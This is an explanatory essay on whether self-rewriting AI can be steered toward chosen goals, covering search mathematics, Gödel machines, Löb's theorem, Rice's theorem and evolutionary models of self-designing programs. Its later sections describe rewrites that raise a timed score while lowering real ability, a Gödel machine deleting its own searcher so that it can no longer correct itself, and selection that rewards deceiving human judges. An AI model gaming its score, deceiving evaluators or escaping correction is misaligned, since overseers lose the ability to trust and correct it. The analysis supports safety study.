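# Whether an AI that rewrites its own code can aim at a chosen outcome

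## What self-rewriting is and where direction can come from

A self-modifying program changes its own source code, settings or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that store what it has learned). The changed version runs next and may make the next change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that self-modifying code has a long history in computer science, where it served as an alternative to conditional branches, the "if this, then that" of a program. In that use, the programmer plans every change in advance. Systems built on large language models can now write changes to themselves that nobody planned. A long series of such changes might have no overall direction, or it might lead to whatever a systematic search finds or to an outcome somebody chose.

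An AI that rewrites its own code can move toward a chosen outcome even if every edit is random, because something can score each edited version and a rule can discard those that score badly. Animal breeders similarly choose which animals breed, but not which mutations occur. How well the method works depends on what the score measures and how much it indicates about the remaining distance to the goal.

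### What counts as a program's own code

For an AI system, "its own code" is ambiguous. It can mean the agent code, which is the ordinary program around a language model, including its prompts, tools and workflow. For example, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as evolving coding agents around a frozen language model. Agent code is also called "scaffolding". The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts methods first by whether they change the scaffolding or the model, then by the signal that drives the change.

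"Code" can also mean a model's weights. These normally change through training, in which an optimizer calculates from many examples how to adjust each one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) prevented a model from using an optimizer and let it write new values into its own weights with short programs.

In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), a coding agent edits the program that trains an image model to mark out solar panels. This is self-rewriting only in a loose sense, because the agent changes how another model is trained. It would be self-rewriting in the strict sense if the newly trained model took over as the agent.

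*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that doesn't depend on these differences. An edit script is a finite list of patches. Each patch specifies a block of the program, a position in that block, the number of symbols to remove and a string to put in their place. A self-modification step is a pair of programs in which the first outputs the source of the second by running its stored operators on its own source. A trajectory is a finite sequence of steps. The definition of a step doesn't require the second program to be better than the first, so any direction has to come from something else.

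### Proposal, score, retention

Most systems that move in a direction run the same loop. A proposal step produces a candidate edit, which then receives a score (a number or verdict, also called fitness, utility or reward). The system applies a retention rule to choose which versions to keep and build on, and repeats. An edit is directed if it is chosen because something in the program or its records suggests it will raise the score, and random if it is drawn without regard to its likely effect on the score.

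The solar-panel experiment uses the simplest form of the loop. The system keeps a proposed edit Δ to the current training program *c* if the edited program's score, *m(c + Δ)*, is higher than the current score, *m(c)*. Otherwise it restores *c*. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true panel areas on 256 validation images after an hour of training. The system also rejects an edit if the run crashes. The agent can change the loss function or the training schedule, but not the program that computes the score.

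Small details of the retention rule matter. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) uses nearly the same loop for a model that sets transmission power in a mobile network. The loop keeps an edit only if it improves the score by more than 0.0005. The experimenters calibrated that margin by repeating identical runs; without it, the loop would sometimes keep an edit that scored higher only by chance. Thousands of chance gains can also add up across a search, so they scored the winning program again on held-out data, which had played no part in the selection.

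*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes designs that keep a growing archive of earlier versions, rather than a single current best, and sample from it to choose the next version to edit. The procedure for proposing changes can also be part of the editable program, as in the "hyperagents" discussed in *Agentic Large Language Models*, which warns that keeping the process from degenerating becomes a challenge with more open-ended methods. *Recursive Self-Editing* addresses a similar worry, that repeated self-training can drift, by accepting an edit only if it passes a fixed outside check whose problems the editor never sees.

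### Where a chosen outcome can sit

In the solar-panel loop, people define the outcome from outside by setting the score. The training program contains no statement that solar panels matter and doesn't need one, because the retention rule discards anything that fails to mark them out.

The outcome can instead be represented inside the program, as a goal that the program consults. Such a goal can shape which edits the program proposes, before any are scored. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, works this way. A language model partly does too when it reads an instruction to reduce a certain kind of failure and reasons about which edit would do so. Real systems often combine a stated goal, which the model consults, with an outside test that determines which edits are kept. Because an internal goal is part of the program, an edit may be able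 to change it.

If no outcome is specified anywhere, the program either drifts or searches for novelty, keeping versions because they differ from earlier ones. Drift can still be predictable. Suppose a string of 40 bits changes by one random flip at a time, every flip is kept, and a bit counts as correct if it matches a target string. When 10 bits are correct, the next flip adds a correct one with probability 3/4. At 20 the odds are even, and at 30 the next flip removes a correct bit with probability 3/4. The number of correct bits stays near 20 because most strings match the target in about half their positions. Unguided edits to real software presumably tend to produce broken programs, since those are the most common kind of altered program, and nobody would choose that outcome.

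### Finding a 40-bit string

The same toy problem shows how much a score can help. If the wanted outcome is one hidden 40-digit string of zeros and ones, blind guessing takes 2^40 tries on average, about 1.1 trillion. Never repeating a failed guess only halves that number.

Now let the score count the correct bits. The program flips one bit at random and keeps the flip unless the score falls, a procedure known as randomized local search. If *m* bits are wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability *m*/40, so the next improvement takes 40/*m* flips on average. From the worst start, with every bit wrong, the expected total is

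40/40 + 40/39 + … + 40/2 + 40/1 = 40 × H₄₀ ≈ 171,

where H₄₀ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40 ≈ 4.28 is the 40th harmonic number. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector problem, and *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the general theorem. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, worked out the case of a random start, which for 40 bits comes to about 143 flips. Starting with half the bits already right saves so little because the end is the slow part: the last wrong bit alone takes 40 flips on average.

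So the search finishes more than six billion times faster than blind guessing, even though every proposal in it is still random. Doerr and Doerr point out that the procedure behaves identically for any score that rises whenever a wrong bit turns right, so one bit could be worth a thousand points and another a tenth of a point without changing the 171. But if the score counted wrong bits, the same rule would arrive at the exact opposite of the wanted string, just as fast.

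Suppose next that the score shows only whether all the bits are right. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) analyses this case, named after the needle in a haystack. Until the search hits the target, every string has the same score, so no flip counts as worse and the rule keeps them all. The search therefore drifts aimlessly, as in the previous section. The paper's formula gives about 1.13 trillion steps for 40 bits, slightly worse than guessing, because a random walk tends to return to strings it has already tried. A stricter rule that kept only improvements would do even worse, because it would never move unless it started one flip from the target.

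A more tolerant target helps somewhat. If the score accepts any string with at most five wrong bits, the same formula gives roughly 2.3 million steps, which is far fewer than a trillion but still thousands of times more than counting takes. A score alone is therefore not enough to make a search efficient. The score must rise with partial progress, in steps small enough for a single edit to achieve.

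Better proposals also help, though less in this example. With the counting score, a program could flip the bits one at a time, keep each flip that helps, and finish in at most 40 flips. *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) reports that about 2*n*/log *n* well-designed questions are enough to identify a string of *n* bits. For 40 bits that is around 15, although the formula is accurate only for long strings. Methods that mutate one parent at a time and treat all positions and both bit values alike need on the order of *n* log *n* questions. Well-designed questions therefore reduce the number needed by a factor of about ten compared with random flips, while changing from an all-or-nothing score to a counting one reduced it by a factor of billions.

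The example favors the method because whoever writes a score that counts correct bits must already have the answer. People who want a better program usually cannot write it down and can only test for some of its effects. Good code may also be many edits away from the current version, with every version in between broken. Most practical scores fall between the counting score and the needle.

### Turing's version of the question

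Alan Turing raised the matter in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. A copy of the typescript in the Turing Archive, *AMT/B/1*, dates the lecture to 20 February 1947. According to the timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, it was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence, and the first working stored-program computer came sixteen months later.

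Turing's lecture describes two kinds of self-alteration. The first is a programming trick in which the machine adds a number to one of its own instructions once a calculation is accurate enough, and the altered instruction takes it out of a loop. The second is open-ended. Turing imagined instruction tables (programs, in today's terms) that could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After a while they might have changed beyond recognition but still deliver the kind of results people originally wanted, far more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

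The problem of direction is to say what counts as a "good reason", and Turing knew that he had not solved it. Letting a machine alter its instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience, he said, "but this of course does not get us very far". (Fan and colleagues use this sentence as their epigraph but omit that clause.) He suggested that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards. He thought chess was a good place to start because the opponent's moves would provide this contact automatically.

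Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) came close to describing the loop. He proposed to build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes in it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, partly because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. Equally important, the experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations". An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of the kind of change that will cure it, which makes the change a directed edit, though one made by a human.

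The paper also anticipates the problem of a score that conveys little information. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, Turing argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His remedy was to add a second channel for orders in a symbolic language, which moved part of the goal from the score into the program. The machine would store these orders as "imperatives" and carry out each one as soon as it classed that imperative as well established.

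Turing still preferred random search to systematic search for the purpose of learning, which he described as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". He compared the two methods on the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the 31st try, whereas random picks would need about 150 on average. But he expected learning to have very many satisfactory solutions, and he feared that a systematic search might begin in an enormous region that held none.

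### A program in the experimenter's place

Fan and colleagues tested whether a program can trace its own weaknesses in place of the experimenter. They gave four models from one family (2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters) access to their own weights and their graded answers to mathematics problems. Each model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. All four had the same visible fault, answers that ran on until they hit the length limit.

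The smallest model made no edit. The two middle ones added random noise to their weights, and the noise broke them. The 4-billion-parameter model's tests showed that each edit was ruinous, but it kept adding more and withdrew them all only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It submitted one edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Random proposals were harmless in the 40-bit search because the rule undid every bad flip. Here, the 4-billion model did not undo its bad edits before adding more, and the 9-billion model's tests could not detect the damage.

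The largest model instead compared its internal states on finished answers with those on unfinished ones, and slightly weakened the difference between them in one early layer. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, each with a check on reserved problems before submission, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best of the three gained 6.6 points.

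A second task gives clearer evidence that the model traced a fault to its cause, because the researchers had planted the fault themselves. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The intact model, told only that some values were corrupt, measured the copy's matrices and found one with a weight 1,397 times the median. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, and the copy's score recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Testing the changes separately confirmed the diagnosis. The change to the matrix the model had identified brought the score to 55.0% on its own, while the other 19 changes alone left the copy broken.

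These results come from a preprint and from very few sessions per model size. The eight sessions do not form a chain of rewrites, because each started from the original weights. At the answer length that all four sizes shared, the largest model did not improve itself either. It tried an edit but withdrew it after the edit missed the threshold.

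## What can be proved about a program that improves itself

The models in Fan and colleagues' experiment judged their edits by running themselves on sample problems, and a sample can mislead. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a stricter design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine keeps a change only if it can prove mathematically that the change serves a goal the designer wrote down. This makes it the clearest case of fully aimed self-rewriting.

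### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, searches for rewrites of the whole software, including itself, and for proofs that those rewrites are useful.

The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Hardware axioms describe how the computer's memory changes from one cycle to the next. One might be that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere. Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may describe a single, predictable world, or only a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. Other axioms set the penalty for computing and the value of particular inputs, and supply arithmetic and probability theory.

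Another group of axioms describes the machine's initial code, which includes the searcher and the axioms themselves. A program can contain its own description without needing an endless series of further descriptions. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. According to the theorem, for any mechanical procedure *f* that turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f(e)*. If *f(e)* is the program "do such-and-such with the text *e*", then *e* does such-and-such with its own text. In practice, programmers achieve this with a template and a quoted copy of the template. Inserting the copy into the template yields the complete program. The simplest example prints its own source and stops.

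The designer sets the machine's goal by choosing its utility function *u*. In its standard form, *u* is the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the machine's life ends at time *T*. A designer could also use the worst-case sum. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine must find a short round trip through all the points of a network. The only reward arrives at time *T* and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest trip found by then. A different utility function would change the machine's goal without changing the rest of the design.

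The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line, or record the present contents of memory as a fact. No instruction allows an invalid step, so a finished proof needs no separate check. The same programs also write candidate replacement software into a part of memory called *switchprog*. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

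*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

The left side is the utility of handing control to *switchprog* at time *t*₁. The right side is the utility of continuing with the current software, which would keep searching for other rewrites. A proof only has to establish which side is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be possible to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time the switch takes, without knowing the total utility.

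To make the switch, a checking routine confirms that enough time remains before *t*₁, changes one bit from 0 to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. The new program can then overwrite the searcher, the axioms, the utility function and everything else that the hardware does not reserve.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can state formally. If the axioms don't contradict each other, every rewrite that follows a proved target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another rewrite later.

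The proof relies on the right side of the target theorem, which already includes every alternative the searcher would find if it kept searching. If waiting for one of them were worth more, the inequality would be false and the searcher could not prove it. The search for the 40-bit string, by contrast, compared its current string with one neighbour at a time.

The left side covers the whole future after the switch, so the first proof has to account for every later rewrite. It also has to use the present utility function. The machine could adopt a new function that promised huge rewards for nothing only if it proved that doing so was good by the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) similarly concludes that, for agents in general, self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future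 by its current utility function.

In the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the others that this searcher would reach from these axioms on this hardware. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach.

Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough to ensure good results in the real world, because consistent axioms can still be false. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof involves a world where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. He notes elsewhere that in such a world the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If the axioms described a working lever but the real one was broken, the machine could prove that pressing the lever forever was best, delete the searcher, and then be unable to correct the mistake.

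### The price of requiring proof

Someone has to write the environment axioms, which is impossible for most real tasks. A coding agent would need axioms about its users, their future requests and all the other software its code calls. Schmidhuber proposes adding the axioms of probability theory so that the machine can reason about expected results. This deals with uncertainty within a stated set of possible worlds, but someone still has to specify that set. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the prior probabilities over environments are arbitrary, so a logical proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

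The machine also has to pass up useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it includes enough arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. A machine with limited time and memory also misses improvements whose proofs are too long.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sound proof system misses infinitely many true improvements even when the score is very simple. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. A rewrite from *p* to *q* is an improvement if *p* scores 0 and *q* scores 1. Running *q* for long enough will confirm that it outputs 1, but if *p* keeps running, no amount of waiting can confirm that it will never output 1. A computer can list everything that a formal system proves, but no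 computer can list all the true improvements of this kind, so a sound system must miss some. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to the ones it proves would complete the list, so it must miss infinitely many.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's utility exists, humans cannot do much either. That is fair as a claim about proofs, but engineers routinely accept changes because they passed tests. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper Schmidhuber co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and colleagues, approximates one with coding agents and also uses test results in place of proofs.

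### Levin's universal search

Even when a proof exists, the machine has to find it. Schmidhuber's initial searcher uses a version of universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. The method tries all programs and gives shorter ones more time. In phase *i*, it runs every program whose length *l* is at most *i* bits for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, and erases the effects of each failed attempt. It then moves on to the next phase.

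Suppose a 10-bit program can solve the problem in 1,024 steps. It gets only 512 steps in phase 19, so it doesn't finish until phase 20, when it gets 1,024. The method uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for phase *i* to at most 2^*i* steps. All 20 phases together take fewer than 2.1 million steps, about 2,000 times as many as the successful program needs on its own.

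In general, Levin's method takes about 2^length times as long as the successful program takes to run, where length is the program's length in bits. This factor does not depend on the program's running time, and in that sense the method is optimal. But the factor doubles with every extra bit. For a 100-bit program, which is only as long as 12 or 13 characters of ordinary text, it is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would take tens of thousands of years to reach such a program, even if the program finished in a single step.

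Universal search is systematic but not aimed. It tries programs in an order fixed in advance by their length and running time, and a near miss doesn't change what it tries next. It needs only a quick test that recognises a solution, so it can solve some needle-in-a-haystack problems that local search can't. If the hidden 40-bit string alternated between 0 and 1, for instance, the search would soon reach a very short program that prints it.

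The factor of 2^length comes from treating all programs of the same length as equally likely. More generally, the factor is about 1/*P*, where *P* is the probability the searcher assigns to the right program before it starts. If a proposal method gave the right program a one-in-a-thousand chance, the factor would fall to about a thousand. Prior knowledge can therefore greatly shorten the search, and a language model trained on human code is one way to supply it.

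Levin's search method is fixed, and Schmidhuber puts its typical slowdown at a factor of far more than 10^1000. His Gödel machine could in principle speed up its own search, because it can replace its searcher once it proves that a replacement is better. But the original searcher has to find the first such proof at its original speed. Schmidhuber suggests that designers supply useful theorems as extra axioms at the start, but he doesn't say which ones.

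### The Löbian obstacle

A machine with a fast searcher would face another difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, when it considered a successor that also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. Their agents "tile", meaning that each one builds a successor of the same kind. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses how the first agent could trust the later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

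Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *S* and acts only when it has proved that the action achieves its goal. It considers building a faster successor that uses the same system and the same rule. The agent cannot work out every future action of the successor in advance, or the successor would be of little use. But it can prove in general that the successor will act only if *S* proves *A*, where *A* is the statement that the action achieves the goal. To conclude that the action will achieve the goal, the agent must still infer *A* from "*S* proves *A*".

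The step looks harmless, because the agent already accepts whatever it proves in *S*. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks it. A consistent system *S* can prove "if *S* proves *A*, then *A*" only when it can already prove *A* itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's programs do:

1. Let *L* be the sentence "if *S* proves *L*, then *A*".
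2. If *S* proves *L*, it can also prove that it does so, and the two facts together give *A*.
3. *S* can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if *S* proves *L*, then *S* proves *A*".
4. Suppose that *S* also proves "if *S* proves *A*, then *A*". Combined with step 3, this gives "if *S* proves *L*, then *A*", which is *L*.
5. So *S* proves *L* and, by step 2, it proves *A*.

A system that trusted its own proofs in this way for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

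Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the problem by describing a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. Suppose the assistant reports that it has proved the statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine can conclude only that the statement is provable, so it has to get the proof and check every line. The same problem arises in the machine's own reasoning if it finds a short proof that an astronomically long proof exists.

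The obstacle suggests that many target theorems will be hard to prove or unprovable, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites whose target theorem the machine has already proved. The machine can switch to a fixed routine, such as pressing a lever, without trusting any later proofs, but switching to another proof-searching program seems to require that trust, because the new program's value depends on the rewrites it will make.

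One workaround is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. Let *S*₁ be *S*₀ plus the axiom that everything *S*₀ proves is true, and build *S*₂ from *S*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *S*₁ can then trust a successor that uses *S*₀. A chain that starts at *S*₁₀ reaches *S*₀ after ten rewrites, and the agent there can no longer justify a successor in this way. This preserves the goal for a fixed number of generations, but each generation can prove less than the one before.

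Weaver considers changing the rule for action so that the machine may act if it proves either *A* or that *S* proves *A*. This solves the problem with the assistant. But the machine might prove only that "*A* is true or *S* proves *A*", without being able to establish which. The new rule wouldn't permit it to act then, even though either case should be enough.

Weaver's own solution adds a notion of "assertibility" to the system, meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer from a statement that it is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring a statement from its assertibility. With this restriction, the enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and the machine can use assertibility as its permission to act. Weaver also proves that if *S* is sound (proves only truths), the enlarged system never proves a false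 statement of arithmetic to be assertible. But the machine cannot derive the soundness of *S*, so the people who install the system have to take it on trust.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Its agents know only true things and have consistent beliefs, but they do not always know whether they know something. This weakens the self-checking used to prove Löb's theorem enough that the theorem no longer follows. The model suits agents with imperfect information about the world, but it is less clear how it would help a machine that needs exact knowledge of its own reasoning to justify each rewrite.

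### Rice's theorem and automatic tests

If proof is too demanding, an automatic test that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite might be enough, but it can't be fully general. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem concerns what programs compute, so it doesn't rule out a test of something like the length of their text.

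Moser and colleagues apply this to self-improvement, using the same score as before. Their argument starts with a program *p* that outputs 0 and any test that always stops with a verdict. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program *q* that obtains its own text and runs the test on the rewrite from *p* to *q*. Program *q* then outputs 0 if the test accepts the rewrite and 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a rewrite that improves nothing or rejects a real improvement.

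Several obvious fixes fail. A similar construction defeats a program that only has to find one improvement in a stream of proposals, even if the program can read the code that generates them. No test that flips coins can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair either, because an ordinary program could work through all the coin sequences and calculate which verdict is more likely. Keeping the test secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to a human judge, but that doesn't make the judge reliable.

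Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but a designer usually needs one that is right only about the candidates at hand. Some programs are easy to check. For example, a one-line program that outputs 1 and stops will clearly output 1. A cautious test can accept only the programs it can verify, so it never accepts a bad rewrite but misses some good ones. Designers can also restrict edits to kinds whose effects a program can always determine.

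A time limit also removes the difficulty. If the score counts only what a program does within *T* steps, a test can run each of a finite list of candidates for *T* steps and choose correctly. The program *q* is no longer an obstacle, because running the whole test inside itself would take more than *T* steps, so it scores 0. Schmidhuber answers Rice similarly, arguing that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, so the infinite domains in the theorem hardly matter to it.

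But a time limit changes what the score measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which every step raises the timed score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, the first version solves them all, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each rewrite makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five rewrites, the timed score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. The test measures the timed score correctly throughout, and no rewrite is designed to falsify it. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

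### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, apply to search in general. They show that any two methods of searching a finite set of candidates do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, provided neither method tests the same candidate twice. A carefully reasoned search therefore does no better on average than a random one, or than one that always moves toward lower scores.

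The reason is that under such an average, past results carry no information about untested candidates. Suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible assignments of scores. If the first candidate scores 1, four assignments remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so there is no reason to prefer either.

In the 40-bit search, very few of the possible ways to score the strings are helpful. If each of the 2^40 strings can receive any score from 0 to 40, the number of possible assignments has about 1.8 trillion digits. Only 2^40 of these assignments, a number with 13 digits, give each string the number of its bits that match some hidden target. In almost all the rest, neighbouring strings have unrelated scores, so keeping the flips that raise the score gives no advantage.

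The theorems apply only when problems come from a uniform distribution over a finite set, so Schmidhuber rejects some readers' conclusion that no general problem solver can exist. Real programming tasks do not come from such a distribution. Two versions of a program that differ in one line often behave alike on most inputs, so the score of one is evidence about the other. A search that starts from good versions can use this similarity, though it would do worse on problems where similar programs had opposite scores. Levin's method relies instead on the solution having a short program, a regularity that most long strings lack because they have no description much shorter than themselves.

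A program that rewrites itself can therefore beat blind search only if the edits it proposes suit the way scores vary across possible versions of the program. The designer can build in that fit, or the program can learn it from earlier edits if future tasks resemble past ones.

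## Mathematical models of an aim over many rewrites

Even a program whose edits are mostly harmful can improve for a long time if something discards the harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of its edits raise its score by one point and 99% lower it by one. Over 1,000 edits, the program loses 980 points on average if it accepts every edit, but gains 10 on average if it keeps only the improvements.

The test has to be very reliable, though. If it accepts every improvement but also lets through a fraction *e* of the harmful edits, the average change per step is 0.01 − 0.99*e*, which is negative when *e* exceeds about 1%. Even with a test that catches 98% of the harmful edits, the program gets worse on average.

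The odds in this example never change. If a program also edits the way it proposes edits, improvements may become rarer or more common.

### Programs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to programs that design their own successors. The model follows a population of programs from one generation to the next.

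A matrix *Q* describes the proposals. Its entry *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m*, if it produces a successor at all, produces program *n*. A second matrix, *F*, has each program's score on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The score is the amount of computing that people give to a program's descendants, which they may base on a measured task or on their own judgment. People control *F* because they can refuse to run what a program designs, but they do not control *Q* because they cannot decide what it will design.

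If the vector *y*(*t*) lists the amount of each program in generation *t*, then

*y*(*t* + 1) = *QF* *y*(*t*).

*F* multiplies each program by its score, and *Q* then divides the result among the successors. After *t* generations the population is (*QF*)^*t* *y*(0).

A small example shows why a program's own score is a poor guide to how its line will grow. Program A scores 3, but all its descendants score 1. Program B and all its descendants score 2. If each starts with one unit, A's line has 3 units after one generation and B's has 2. A's line then stays at 3, while B's reaches 4 after two generations and 1,024 after ten.

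Biologists usually assume that mutations are small and roughly reversible. Harris drops both assumptions and arranges the programs on an infinite tree, where a successor may have little in common with its parent and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier point. Even the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

### Selection and redesign

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parent and offspring. For the average score, it is

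change in average score = (variance of scores ÷ average score) + (average difference between successors and their parents).

The second term weights each parent by its share of the population after selection. Harris derives the equation for organisms, but the algebra is the same when programs make the changes.

Suppose that half of a population of programs scores 1 and the other half scores 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the selection term is 1/2. The better programs receive three-quarters of the computing, which would raise the average to 2.5 if all successors matched their parents. If successors instead score 0.6 points less than their parents on average, the new average is 1.9, because the loss from redesign exceeds the 0.5-point gain from selection.

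Without the redesign term, the average score could never fall, because a variance is never negative. The redesign term is usually negative in biology, since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. It could be positive for programs that design their successors well, and the average score would then rise even if people gave every program the same resources.

### Why the score can fall to zero

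Harris measures a line's long-run success by its "lineage exponent", the line's average growth factor per generation. Let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total amount of program *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent is the limit of *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows, if that limit exists. It is 1 for program A above and 2 for program B. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces.

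In one of Harris's examples, selection finds the best outcome even though every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first program scores 1, and the size of the change halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so scores can approach 2 but never reach it. A program whose first change was for the worse scores 1/2, and none of its descendants can score above 1, so its exponent is 1. The exponent of its better sibling is 2. Eventually, nearly the whole population descends from an unbroken run of early improvements.

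This works because better successors keep appearing. If each program on the tree has only one possible successor, the scores may fall towards zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4. People still control *F*, but they have no alternatives to choose from. Taking resources away from a bad program helps only if there is a better one to receive them.

### Locked copies

One remedy is to require every program to have at least a fixed probability, *η*, of producing a successor that scores no worse than itself. Harris shows that the population's long-run average growth factor is then at least *η* times the best reachable score. This guarantee is weak because the average score can still rise and fall forever.

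A stronger condition is that every program has at least probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same score and produces only more locked copies. If scores also have an upper limit, the average score converges to the best reachable value.

For example, if the best reachable score is 10 and *η* is 10%, the proof can use a threshold between 9 and 10, such as 9.5, and the group of locked copies that score above it. Some reachable program scores more than 9.5, perhaps 9.8, and once its locked copies appear, they multiply by 9.8 every generation.

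Everything outside the group multiplies by at most 9.5. This is obvious for programs that score 9.5 or less. If an unlocked program scores more than 9.5, at least 10% of its successors are in the group, so the number left outside multiplies by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The group therefore takes over, and since the argument works for thresholds arbitrarily close to 10, the average converges to 10.

The theorem does not show how fast the population changes. A program counts as reachable if the chance of producing it is above zero. Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a design with a one-in-a-trillion chance is present as a tiny fraction that can grow. With a growth advantage of 1% per generation, it would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as all the other programs combined. A real data centre running a few thousand programs would probably never produce it.

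The score converges because nearly all the programs in the final population are locked copies that no longer redesign themselves. The model also assumes that a program's score never changes. If people later wanted something different, few unlocked programs would remain to design it.

It also matters that scores have an upper limit, as the percentage of tests passed does. If the score has no limit, as with profit, each generation can produce a new program that scores so highly that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If 10% of those successors are locked copies and nearly all the others score zero, close to 90% of the population keeps scoring zero while the average rises without limit.

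### When deception also raises the score

A high score is useful to people only if it tracks what they want. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness is a continuous function of its score, the population's expected usefulness converges along with the score. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for almost all programs to score near the maximum.

Harris also considers a score that adds two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who judge the program. Suppose usefulness contributes up to 6 points and deception up to 4. If every program can leave locked copies, and some reachable programs come arbitrarily close to both limits at once, the average score converges to 10. This can happen only if the average points from usefulness approach 6 and those from deception approach 4, so selection maximizes both.

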